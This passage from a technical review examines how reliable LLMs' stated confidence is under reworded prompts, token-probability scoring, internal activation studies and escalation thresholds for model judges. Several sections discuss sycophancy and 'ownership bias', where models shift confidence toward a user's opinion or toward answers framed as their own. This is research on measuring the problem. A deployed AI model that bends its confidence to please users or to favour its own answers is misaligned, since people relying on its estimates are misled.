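These gaps can distort comparisons between methods. A common measure is the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of rejected answers. Software often joins the points with straight lines, which gives a method credit for combinations of accuracy and rejection that no threshold can produce. With straight lines, the best of five methods for Qwen3-32B was to sample four answers and count how many agreed. This method can produce very few different confidence values. When Merdjanovska and colleagues used steps instead of straight lines, this method's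 area fell from 0.808 to 0.683 and it ranked last.

They also propose a remedy for models with available token probabilities, which is to average the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model writes "95", with probabilities of 0.7 for 9 and 0.3 for 8 as the tens digit, and 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0 as the units digit. The weighted average is 87 for the tens and 4 for the units, so the system records 91. This requires no extra call to the model. On the film reviews, it increased the number of distinct scores from 8 to 630, and rejecting 28.1% of the labels was now enough to make the rest at least 98% accurate. Averaged over four datasets, the AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the main benefit is having more thresholds to choose from, not a better ranking.

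Merdjanovska and colleagues didn't test whether the weighted scores are steadier when someone rewords the confidence question. I expect the weighted scores would make flips more predictable, though perhaps not rarer, because a small shift could no longer move half of all answers across a threshold at once.

When the same researchers tried a scale from 0 to 9, the reports bunched even more, mostly at 8 and 9. The area under the curve hardly changed, rising from 0.713 to 0.716 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.771 to 0.773 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Dai and Wang's data, a 0–10 scale was also not clearly better than 0–100. Shortening the scale may therefore not be enough to improve the reports, and it is still unclear why a 0–20 scale in particular would improve them.

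### Replies without a usable number

A confidence question can also fail to produce a number that the software can read. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small open-weight models on 500 examples from each of five benchmarks. They worded each task in five ways and asked for confidence in a follow-up call. When Mistral-7B was given one of the paraphrases, the software could read a confidence number in only 0.2% of replies on film reviews, 0.6% on news topics and 4.6% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. With most other versions, it could read a number in at least 80% of replies. Averaging over all the versions would have made a nearly complete failure with one prompt look like a moderate problem with all of them.

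The researchers also compared two response formats for the follow-up question, a decimal from 0 to 1 and a percentage. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, average confidence given as a decimal exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. All five main models remained overconfident with percentages, and for four of them the gap changed by less than 10 points. But the format affected which combinations of model and task produced unreadable replies.

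Researchers handle unreadable replies in different ways. When averaging the calibration results, Karmakar and Chatterjee left out any combination of model, task and prompt with fewer than 80% readable replies. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) counted an unreadable confidence as zero, which affected up to 5.9% of the questions for one method. Cacioli treated unreadable replies as missing at random, then found that they were more common for correct answers (18.8%) than for wrong ones (10.1%).

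A deployed system has to handle answers that come without a readable confidence score. If it rejects them, an answer accepted with a score of 0.95 under one confidence question would be rejected under another that yields no readable score. A study that drops unreadable replies would miss this change.

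## Who is said to have written the answer, how it is spelled, and what text comes before it

Changing how an answer appears in the prompt can change a model's reported confidence, even if the confidence question stays the same. A developer might use another accepted name for the answer, put different text before it, or present it as the user's words instead of the model's. Some of these changes have no bearing on whether the answer is correct, but others might, so not every shift in confidence they cause is a measurement error.

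### Giving the model an answer to rate

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on each of four question sets (20 combinations). They used a prompt from Tian and colleagues to request a guess on a line starting with "Guess:" and a probability on a line starting with "Probability:". To control which answer the model rated, Kim and Kang used software to fill in the "Guess:" line, so the model wrote only the probability. They didn't tell the model where the answer came from.

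Inserting text this way might affect the reported confidence, whatever the text is. As a control, Kim and Kang inserted the answer that the model had given earlier. The question and answer were then the same as before, so any change in confidence had to come from the procedure. The average changed by at most 0.022 in each of the 20 combinations, and 96.9% of the individual reports did not change. A much larger shift with a different inserted answer must therefore come from that answer.

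### Another accepted name

For each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, Kim and Kang inserted two names that the benchmark accepts as correct, its main reference answer and the first alternative on its list. Reported confidence averaged 0.114 higher for the reference answer. The gap was 0.152 when the two names differed by more than capitals or punctuation, and −0.002 when they didn't.

A gap of 0.152 is larger than any average shift that Meyer and colleagues found when they reworded the confidence question. It also understates the typical movement, because it is a signed average. The effect ranged from 0.030 for Llama-3-8B, barely above the limit set by the control, to 0.225 for Qwen3.5-9B.

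Familiar wording may explain much of the gap. When a model answered correctly on its own, its answer matched the reference 77% of the time and the first alternative only 18% of the time. Across all four question sets, confidence differed by only 0.005 between a model's own correct answer and a differently written reference. So a change of spelling doesn't always affect confidence much, and the problem seems to be names the model would rarely use itself.

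Some of the alternatives may also be bad answers. According to *What's in a Name?* (2021), TriviaQA's alternatives come from Wikipedia. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) examined Wikipedia's redirects, which forward readers from one title to another. Some redirects are common mistakes, such as "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo, and others forward a book's title to its author. If TriviaQA's list contains similar entries, lower confidence in them could be appropriate.

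A model may also fail to link two names for the same person. Nishida and colleagues changed only the name of the subject in factual questions and found that 13 models handled small spelling differences better than aliases and abbreviations. If a model recognizes Stevie Wonder but not his birth name, Stevland Hardaway Judkins, lower confidence in an answer that uses the birth name is reasonable. Kim and Kang don't break down their result by type of name, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.152 comes from bad entries or unfamiliar names.

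### A correct answer against a plausible wrong one

Kim and Kang also compared the correct reference answer with a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence on average. It scored higher in 32% of the 12,540 pairs, the same in 46% and lower in 22%. Choosing the answer with higher confidence, and guessing when they tied, would be right 55% of the time (own arithmetic), compared with 50% for guessing alone.

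On TriviaQA, reported confidence was 0.074 higher for the reference answer than for the wrong answer, but 0.019 lower for the first alternative name of the correct answer than for the wrong answer. A system that used these reports to check answers would therefore, on average, rate a wrong answer above a correct one that used a less common name.

The test is hard because it includes only questions that at least one other model got wrong, and the rating model itself answered 23.6% of them correctly. Accuracy that low could explain a small gap. But it should also lead to low confidence, and the plausible wrong answers received 0.761 on average. The models did give low ratings to answers taken from unrelated questions, which averaged 0.183. Their ratings seem to have depended more on whether an answer was the right type than on whether it was correct.

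When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and 0.008 more than the correct one. Whatever led the model to produce the answer probably also makes it rate the answer highly. A named author can't explain the difference, because all the answers appeared in the same place without attribution.

### Token scores depend on the text before the answer

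Kim and Kang's main experiment shows that token scores are even more sensitive to context, although they don't involve asking the model anything. The researchers recorded each answer with its stated confidence, then calculated its token score after different introductory texts. Their token score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so an answer with two tokens that have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$.

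Chat software marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant, the model's role. In the simplest context, the user's turn contained the question and "Answer:", and the assistant's turn began with the recorded answer. The most elaborate context was the confidence prompt that originally produced the answer.

| Text before the recorded answer | Mean token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
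| Question and "Answer:", both in the user's turn | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question in the user's turn, "Answer:" in the assistant's | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| The same, plus an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| Full confidence prompt, then "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The average score for the same answers rose from 0.149 to 0.732. The AUROC also rose in all 20 combinations, so the order of the answers changed too. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so on average it ranked answers better than the token score did in the simplest context, but worse than the token score did in the original context.

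Changing the context reversed whether stated confidence or the token score was better in eight of the 20 combinations by AUROC and in eight by ECE. These counts include only reversals in which the 95% intervals exclude zero in both contexts. A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which signal to use from the same answers and stated confidence.

The token scores were too low on average in 18 combinations in the simplest context and too high in all 20 in the original one. Their average ECE reflects almost none of this change, at 0.309 in the simplest context and 0.308 in the original one.

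The instruction to give only a short guess accounts for most of the increase in the table, probably because it makes other wordings less likely. After a bare question, a model might begin a full sentence or add an explanation, which leaves less probability for the short answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this effect. The instruction doesn't make the short answer any more likely to be true.

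An answer also gets a higher score in the context that produced it, because the model chose its most probable tokens there. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers with the short-guess instruction and scored both sets with the confidence prompt placed before them. The answers from the confidence prompt scored 0.187 higher on average. In the simplest context, which had produced neither set, the averages differed by only 0.008.

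Xia and colleagues found token scores much steadier, with a mean standard deviation of about 0.05 on PopQA when they reworded the request for the answer. Kim and Kang's two extremes would correspond to a standard deviation of at least 0.29 (own arithmetic). The results don't conflict, because Kim and Kang compared a prompt that had an instruction with one that had none, which is a bigger change than rewording.

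The effect was at least as large in four bigger models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was much smaller for four of the five main models when they answered multiple-choice questions with a letter. The prompts in that test called for only a letter, or a letter and a probability, so there was less room for competing wordings.

Recalibration doesn't make the contexts interchangeable. Kim and Kang fitted a curve in one context to convert token scores into probabilities that an answer was correct, then applied it to the same answers in the other context. In all 20 combinations, the Brier score was worse than with a curve fitted in the context where it was applied, by an average of 0.049 to 0.149 depending on the method and direction. A threshold for token scores therefore has to be set in the context where the system will use it.

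### What to report

Kim and Kang turn their results into a checklist for comparing stated confidence with token scores. The last column shows how much each choice mattered in their experiments. "Gap" means the difference in ECE between the two signals.

| Item | What to report | Effect of a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the answer | Prompt and decoding method | Token score 0.187 lower for answers from another prompt |
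| Scored answer | Confirmation that the token score and correctness label refer to the model's answer | Gap changes by 0.054–0.224 if the reference replaces it |
| Scoring context | Full text before the answer, including chat formatting, and where the answer starts | Gap changes by 0.287 |
| Token aggregation | Method of combining token probabilities | Gap changes by 0.054–0.060 |
| Correctness rule | Grading rule and answer format | Gap changes by 0.005–0.181 |
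| Metrics | A ranking measure such as AUROC as well as ECE | Can favor different signals |
| ECE estimator | Method and bins | Gap changes by 0.004–0.027 |
| Uncertainty | Paired intervals for the gap | 8 clear AUROC reversals instead of 13 apparent ones |
| Supplied answer, if any | Source and exact text | Stated confidence changes by 0.114 |

The list has no separate entry for the confidence question, which in the main experiment was part of the prompt that produced the answer. A developer who asks for confidence in a recorded answer in a later call should add the question's wording and response format to the list.

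### The same answer from the assistant or the user

When Tian and colleagues asked for confidence later in the same conversation, the answer was in the assistant's turn. A developer who asks in a separate chat, as Xiong and colleagues did, usually has to paste the answer into the user's turn.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the difference on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. They tested six open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with three kinds of confidence question: P(True), a percentage, and seven labels from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to equally spaced numbers. The table shows how much higher average confidence was when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

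| Model | P(True) | Percentage | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.134 | 0.081 | 0.237 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.110 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.195 | 0.416 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.070 | 0.354 | 0.461 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.312 | 0.121 | 0.273 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.158 | 0.321 | 0.198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.222 |

Every difference is positive, and the averages for the six open models are 0.158, 0.181 and 0.268. The larger model in a family didn't always have the smaller shift, and Qwen3 30B had the largest shift in the table. On school math, common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options, the open models' average differences were between 0.075 and 0.196.

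Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias" and recommend putting the answer in the user's turn. On MMLU, doing so reduced the open models' average ECE from 0.288 to 0.190 for P(True), from 0.608 to 0.429 for percentages, and from 0.501 to 0.240 for labels.

However, the models hadn't chosen the MMLU answers they rated. The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, so exactly a quarter of the rated answers were correct. Under these conditions, almost anything that lowers confidence improves calibration. Always reporting 0.25 would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.188 (own arithmetic). With the answer in the user's turn, the average Brier scores were 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for labels, so only labels scored better than a constant 0.25, and only slightly. The paper gives no AUROC for the two positions, so it is unclear whether moving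 the answer helps to separate right answers from wrong ones.

The assistant and user versions of the prompts for percentages and labels also differed in more than position. The assistant version asks about "your answer" and the user version about "the answer". The assistant version opens with an instruction to answer the question, while the user version opens with a statement that a question with an answer follows. As printed, the user version never says that the user believes the answer. The result is therefore weak evidence against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast the two.

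### When two prompts ask for the same probability

Equivalent prompts ask for the same probability, so they must provide the same evidence about the answer. Information about an author can be evidence. Suppose a question has two options and a model gives one of them a probability $p$ of being correct. It then learns that a separate source, which is right with probability $a$, chose that option. By Bayes' rule, the new probability should be

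$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $a = 0.7$, this is 0.78, so an increase of 0.18 would be correct rather than a measurement error. With $a = 0.5$, the source is no better than a coin flip and the probability should stay at 0.6.

The same reasoning could justify some of the extra confidence in the assistant's answers, which are usually better than random guesses. Suppose a model can't identify the correct option out of four, but its prior is that the assistant is right 70% of the time. It should then give the assistant's choice a probability of 0.7. In the MMLU experiment, this reasonable prior would make the model overconfident by 0.45 (own arithmetic), because the researchers inserted every option equally often, so only 25% of the inserted answers were correct. The measured ECE therefore isn't a good estimate of how overconfident models are about answers they chose themselves.

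But the formula requires a source separate from the model, and the assistant is the model itself. If the model could draw on everything that led to its answer, the answer would give it no new information. Exceptions include answers that took a long calculation which the model doesn't repeat when it reports its confidence.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, test the evidence explanation better, because the model had chosen the answers itself. Gemma 3 12B picked one of two latitudes for a city and later made a final choice, sometimes with advice from a fictitious second model. The researchers either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Showing the answer raised the model's confidence in it, calculated from token probabilities, by 0.21 and lowered the share of changed answers from 32.5%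 to 13.1%.

In another version, the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model of similar size. The effect disappeared: the model changed 31.3% of answers when the first answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. If the model had treated the visible answer as evidence, the other model's answer should have influenced it at least as much as its own. So the extra confidence in its own answer looks like a bias. The comparison is imperfect because models of similar size can differ in accuracy, and because the paper reports changed answers instead of confidence for this version.

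A cleaner test would give each supposed author the same stated accuracy. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use a related control for sycophancy. They ask for a probability when the model is given no opinion, an unnamed person's opinion or the user's opinion. Anyone's opinion may be useful evidence, so they count only the additional shift toward the user's opinion as sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines factual sycophancy as moving further toward a user's belief than its value as evidence justifies. It warns that suppressing this behavior could also make models worse at using new information. Confidence should therefore not be completely independent of the source.

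By this standard, most of the shift in confidence between accepted names is probably measurement error, because the correct answer is the same and the prompt contains no new evidence about it. The exceptions are shifts caused by incorrect entries in the list of accepted names or by names the model doesn't recognize.

Moving an answer from the assistant's turn to the user's changes the reported confidence, but this change is only partly error, because the two prompts imply different sources for the answer. An estimate of repeatability therefore shouldn't combine it with changes caused by plain rewordings. It can still reverse decisions if a developer moves the answer and keeps the old threshold.

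The small gap in confidence between correct and plausible wrong answers is a different problem. Confidence should change when the claim itself changes, so a small gap means poor discrimination (which Xia and colleagues call low sensitivity).

The token scores 0.149 and 0.732 can both be accurate probabilities of a text after a particular prompt. It is a mistake to treat either as the probability that the answer is correct.

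## Evidence from inside models: is there one confidence behind the different reports?

If rewording a confidence question moves a model's score from 0.85 to 0.75, the new wording may have changed the model's internal estimate of whether its answer is correct, or only how that estimate is turned into a reported number. Researchers have begun to examine models' internal calculations to distinguish between these two explanations.

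On the *one-estimate hypothesis*, the model holds a single internal estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, and each confidence question reads it with some distortion. On the *separate-reports hypothesis*, each question leads the model to work out its own report. Using the notation from the four-answer example, with $z_a$ for the internal estimate for answer $a$, the two are

$$X_{apr} = g_p(z_a) + E_{apr} \qquad \text{and} \qquad X_{apr} = h_p(a) + E_{apr}$$

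Here $g_p$ is a curve specific to prompt $p$ that never falls as the estimate rises. Without this restriction, the one-estimate hypothesis would fit any data. The function $h_p$ can vary from answer to answer.

### What each hypothesis predicts

If there is one estimate behind the reports, a new wording can raise, lower or compress the scores, or create ties, but it can reverse the order of two answers only by chance. In the four-answer example, B scored above C under wording 1 but 0.04 below it under wording 2, while scores from identical requests differed by only 0.02. Separate reports could easily produce that reversal, but a single estimate probably could not.

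The hypotheses also predict different score shifts when the wording changes. If one estimate is behind all the reports, two answers with the same $z_a$ should shift by the same amount, whatever they are about. If the reports are separate, a wording could lower confidence in dates but not in names. This is hard to check because reported scores heap on a few values, so two answers reported at 95 may have quite different estimates behind them.

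Interventions provide a more direct test. If the reports all depend on one internal estimate, raising that estimate should raise the reported confidence under every question, or at least not lower it. If the reports are separate, a change that raises one may leave another unchanged.

The low correlations between response formats reported earlier don't establish whether one confidence estimate lies behind the reports, because noisy reports of a single estimate can also correlate weakly. If two reports correlate with the same estimate at $r_1$ and $r_2$ and their errors are independent, they correlate with each other at $r_1 r_2$. Two reports that each correlate at 0.5 with a shared estimate would therefore correlate with each other at only 0.25.

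A middle position is that the model might hold several relevant quantities, such as how familiar the topic is and how well the answer fits the question, and weight them differently depending on the confidence question.

### Confidence before anyone asks for it

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and the numbers it computes in those layers are called activations. In the models discussed here, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. So if a confidence question comes after the answer, and the text up to the end of the answer is the same each time, rewording the question can change only the activations after the answer.

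Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, found that something like a confidence estimate already exists at the line break after the model's answer. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, which used word labels to rate its confidence in its recorded answers to trivia questions. Pushing the activations at the line break in a "high-confidence" direction raised the reported confidence, and pushing them the other way lowered it. The same change one token later had no effect. The effect peaked at layers 21 to 25 for the line break and at layers 30 to 35 for the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its rating. This suggests that the information moves from the line break to the end of the prompt.

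The researchers then copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. Reported confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer hadn't changed. Control swaps between two questions of similar confidence had less effect.

Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with 10% for six token-probability measures combined, so the estimate reflects more than token probabilities.

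Kumaran and colleagues found a similar role for the line break when they asked for a number from 0 to 100 and when they tested Qwen2.5-7B. This is the best evidence that different reports have a common source. It doesn't show that they come from one estimate, though, because the activations at a single token consist of thousands of numbers, and labels and percentages could depend on different ones. The main experiments repeat the procedure for each format. A more telling test would be to check whether the direction found with labels also changes the reported percentages.

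The information may also travel by other routes. With a short prompt for a digit from 0 to 9, preventing the last token from drawing on the line break changed about 21% of the reports, compared with about 10% in a control. Doing the same with the longer label prompt had no effect. The researchers suspect that the information traveled through the hundred or so tokens between the line break and the last token.

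### Pushing a model to answer or pass

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* asks whether confidence also controls a different response, the choice to pass. The experiment used 1,000 factual questions with four options each and had four phases:

1. The model answered without an option to pass. The researchers recorded a token-based confidence, rescaled to match accuracy on other questions, and then asked for a confidence label in a separate call.
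2. The model saw the same questions with passing as a fifth option. GPT-4o passed on 56.6% of them, and was as likely to pass as to answer when its token-based confidence was about 77%.
3. The researchers changed Gemma 3 27B's activations while it chose between answering and passing.
4. The prompt told the model to pass if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%.

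For the third phase, the researchers picked 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly: 25 on which its preference for its answer over passing was strong and 25 on which it was weak. They took the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction and added multiples of it to the activations on 500 other questions. The largest shift toward low confidence raised the share of questions Gemma passed on from 28.2% to 66.5%, and the largest shift toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

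The change in passing is large, but it is less certain what the direction represents. The researchers built it from the preference for answering over passing, so it may partly encode willingness to answer. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from passing to the real options and 26% to a change in the decision rule. But they calculated that shift from the probabilities of the same five options that determine whether the model passes, so a strong link was almost guaranteed. They also measured how the push affected passing and token probabilities, but testing the one-estimate hypothesis requires measuring how it affects the confidence labels.

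Gemma also wasn't especially good at choosing which questions to skip. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% between the two extremes. If the push didn't change which option Gemma preferred, the additional answers were right about half the time (own arithmetic).

The comparison between labels and token-based confidence is more informative about the hypotheses. Across the four models, the two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. In Gemma, activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variance in the labels and 58% of the variance in token-based confidence. If both measures were linear functions of a single estimate, with independent errors, they would correlate at $\sqrt{0.39 \times 0.58} = 0.48$. A correlation of 0.35, the middle of the observed range, implies that the parts of the two measures that the activations can predict correlate at about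 0.35/0.48, or 0.7 (this report's calculation). That value would be 0 if the reports were unrelated and 1 if both were linear functions of a single estimate. The result fits the researchers' view that both measures partially reflect a richer internal state, but it doesn't rule out a single estimate, because the measures could be different nonlinear functions of it.

The fourth phase contains an unplanned test of rewording. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma hardly ever passed on questions at thresholds below 80%, and above that it passed on only 34.4% of them. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of these, Gemma passed on more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%. The researchers used the paraphrase with the highest rate for the main experiment. A model's confidence may therefore predict its decisions to pass well under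 one wording, even if it hardly ever passes under another.

### Which parts of a model raise its confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that make small models confident in wrong answers. Their main models were Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

For every wrong answer, the researchers made a second prompt with the correct answer in its place and nothing else changed. They measured the model's leaning toward high confidence as

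$$L = \text{mean logit of high numbers} - \text{mean logit of low numbers}$$

where a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. The high numbers ran from 70 to 99 and the low ones from 0 to 30. The researchers kept the cases in which inserting the truth sharply reduced $L$, meaning that the model had been much more confident in its own error.

They then estimated how much each internal connection contributed by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two prompts by the effect that a small change there would have on $L$. They added up these products to rank the model's components. In Qwen, most of the important components were later-layer MLP blocks, which process information within a token. Removing the top 3,000 of Qwen's 527,743 connections eliminated 79% of its leaning toward high confidence on PopQA.

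To see whether the ranking depended on the confidence question, Zhao and colleagues repeated the search in Qwen with three rewordings:

| Confidence question | Mean change in $L$ | Top 5 shared with original | Top 10 shared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −7.07 | 5 | 10 |
| "How certain are you that it is correct?" | −10.63 | 4 | 8 |
| "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | −3.75 | 3 | 7 |
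| "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | −3.35 | 4 | 6 |

The first row compares the original with itself, so the rewordings recovered three or four of the top five components, not five.

How much this overlap means depends on how many components were serious candidates. The model has 612 attention heads and MLP blocks, and two random lists of ten would rarely share even one. But if late MLP blocks rank highly for almost any output, leaving perhaps 15 candidates, two random lists of ten from those would share 6.7 on average (own arithmetic). That explanation is less likely because, when Zhao and colleagues used the same method to find the components that retrieve facts, the top ten had an overlap score equivalent to only three shared components. The model therefore seems to use some of the same components to answer the different confidence questions.

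Two wordings can use the same MLP block without sharing a confidence estimate, because a block performs many calculations and can contribute different amounts for the same answer under each wording. The mean effect differed by a factor of three between the wordings. Some of that difference may be unrelated to wording, since a separate control with the same model and question set gives −8.50, not −7.07, for inserting the correct answer.

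The components that differed also don't prove that the model made separate judgments, because they might only convert one estimate into the requested form. Comparing the change in $L$ for each answer across wordings would be more informative. If the answers with the largest changes under one wording also had the largest changes under the others, that would support a single estimate, even with a threefold difference in the mean change.

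### Confidence in the answer or in having given it

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the components respond to truth. Qwen had, for example, called Henry Feilden an architect when the correct answer was "politician". They replaced its wrong answers with four kinds of substitute:

| Substitute | Example | Mean change in $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Another name for it | political leader | −8.24 |
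| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Any substitute lowered confidence by about the same amount, so these components don't detect that an answer is correct. They seem to favor whatever answer the model gave, which agrees with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in answers presented as their own. However, the original answers in these cases had unusually strong support, so almost any replacement would have lowered $L$.

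*ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It identifies answer-independence, a failure to base confidence on the answer given, as a main cause of overconfidence. Seo, Lim and Kim compared the distribution of confidence reports after a correct answer with the distribution after a wrong one. The two distributions were nearly identical for most questions and very different for a few. Zhao and colleagues selected cases with large differences, so the two papers may describe different parts of the same distribution of differences.

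Even if a model's reported confidence doesn't depend on its answer, it could still come from a single internal estimate. The model could report one stable estimate of the question's difficulty under every wording, like the simulated estimator of Xia and colleagues that ignored the answer.

Seo and colleagues propose additional training, also called ADVICE, to make reports depend more on the answer. This is a different goal from making reports agree across wordings. Dependence on the answer also isn't enough. In the Qwen substitutions, confidence changed a great deal with the answer, but about as much for "priest" as for "politician".

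### Praise, criticism and a toaster

Stated confidence is only weakly related to token probabilities, one possible measure of a model's internal confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 open models. On eight classification tasks, the models gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10 in one reply. Across individual questions, the correlation between stated confidence and the probability of the chosen option averaged only 0.135. When the researchers averaged both measures over each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation was 0.48. Because this higher correlation is between averages, it is of little help in deciding whether to accept a particular answer.

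They also changed the prompt for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some versions began with praise or criticism of the model's earlier work, and others with an irrelevant remark, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster.

| Change to the prompt | Average stated confidence | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
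| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Request to reflect the token probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

The first three changes raised confidence and weakened the correlation, by amounts unlikely to be due to chance. The explicit request did not clearly change either.

The remarks did more than shift every score by the same amount, since a uniform shift can't weaken a correlation. They may have changed how the answers ranked by confidence, which is possible if the reports are separate, or pushed more scores up to the maximum of 10, which could happen even with a single underlying estimate. We can't distinguish these explanations with this design. The remarks also came before the question, so they could have changed the answers and token probabilities.

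Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" because many internal states produce the same reported number. For instance, when two example scores in the prompt were identical, reports bunched together and the correlation fell. This account is close to the one-estimate hypothesis, with the estimate reported coarsely. But a weak correlation with token probability doesn't show that stated confidence is unrelated to everything inside the model. In Gemma, token probabilities explained only a tenth of the variance in stated confidence, while activations explained much more.

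### How the hypotheses fare

The different reports seem unlikely to be completely separate. Gemma had already formed something that influences its reports before it reached the confidence question, and Qwen used many of the same components for different wordings. The high correlations between two wordings in *Look It Up* also suggest that the reports have a large part in common.

The idea of a single estimate, in the strict sense, also fits the evidence poorly. The clearest evidence against it comes from a model's outputs rather than its internals, in Phalod's comparison of two true-or-false prompts. At least 7.2% of Qwen-1.5B's pairs of right and wrong answers changed their relative confidence ranking between the prompts, with no random sampling involved. Ties are rare in such data, so these reversals could not come from applying rising curves to one number.

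The evidence best fits the middle position, that by the end of the answer the model has computed several things that bear on confidence, and it combines them somewhat differently for each confidence question. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a result by Miao and Ungar that also suggests this. They found that the directions in a model's activations for stated confidence and for calibration were at right angles, so activity can change along one without changing along the other.

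On this view, part of each score shift is specific to the answer, and moving the threshold can't correct that part. Averaging over wordings would bring out what the reports have in common, but that may not predict correctness well. In Gemma, activations just before the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, on questions chosen to be hard.

Nearly all of this internal evidence comes from open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and outsiders can't run the same interventions on closed commercial systems. The evidence from GPT-4o consists only of its responses and token probabilities. Xia and colleagues found that answers to different confidence questions were more strongly correlated in larger models, so these models may combine the same information more consistently.

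Reasoning could make a bigger difference than model size. Kumaran and colleagues suppressed reasoning in their main experiments, though they found a similar role for the line break in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before it answers. But a current system may also reason after reading the confidence question, which lets it check its answer again in writing. Its report would then not be limited to what it had computed by the end of the answer, and different wordings of the question could lead to different checks.

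Researchers can still test the prediction about rankings on closed models. They can ask several confidence questions about the same recorded answers, repeat each question, and count how often two answers swap places in the confidence ranking. If swaps are much more common between different wordings than between repeats of the same wording, the model's confidence reports don't all come from a single estimate.

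## Setting and checking a threshold in practice

A developer can act on a confidence score without knowing whether it reflects one internal estimate or several. But she needs a threshold that suits her own system's scores, and she needs to measure how many decisions would change if someone edited the prompt.

### Accept or escalate

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) built such a system around Jev, the commercial model from the earlier negation test. Jev returns probabilities instead of text and judges other models' outputs, for instance by picking the better of two responses. If its probability for the chosen verdict reaches a threshold, the software accepts the verdict. Otherwise GPT-6 Astra, which costs 277 times as much per judgment, decides without seeing Jev's choice. For pairs of responses, the software averages Jev's probabilities over both orders of presentation.

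| Test pairs | Threshold | Jev alone | Combined system | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 0.9 | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 0.9 | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE (400) | 0.95 | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, another model's answers (170) | 0.99 | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

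The researchers chose the threshold for every row on separate labeled pairs. RewardBench mostly tests ordinary preferences, while the other sets test whether an answer to a hard question is correct. The combined system's accuracy stayed close to GPT-6's throughout, but where Jev was weak, the system escalated most pairs and saved little.

The service returns Jev's score directly, so it isn't strictly a self-report. The other language models in the study had to write their probabilities, and they made worse first judges when the researchers later applied the same procedure to them. GPT-4.1 mini stayed within a point of GPT-6 on JudgeBench, but only because the rule accepted just 8% of its verdicts. With GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 3 Flash, the rule accepted far more verdicts and lost 7.4 and 4.4 points, respectively.

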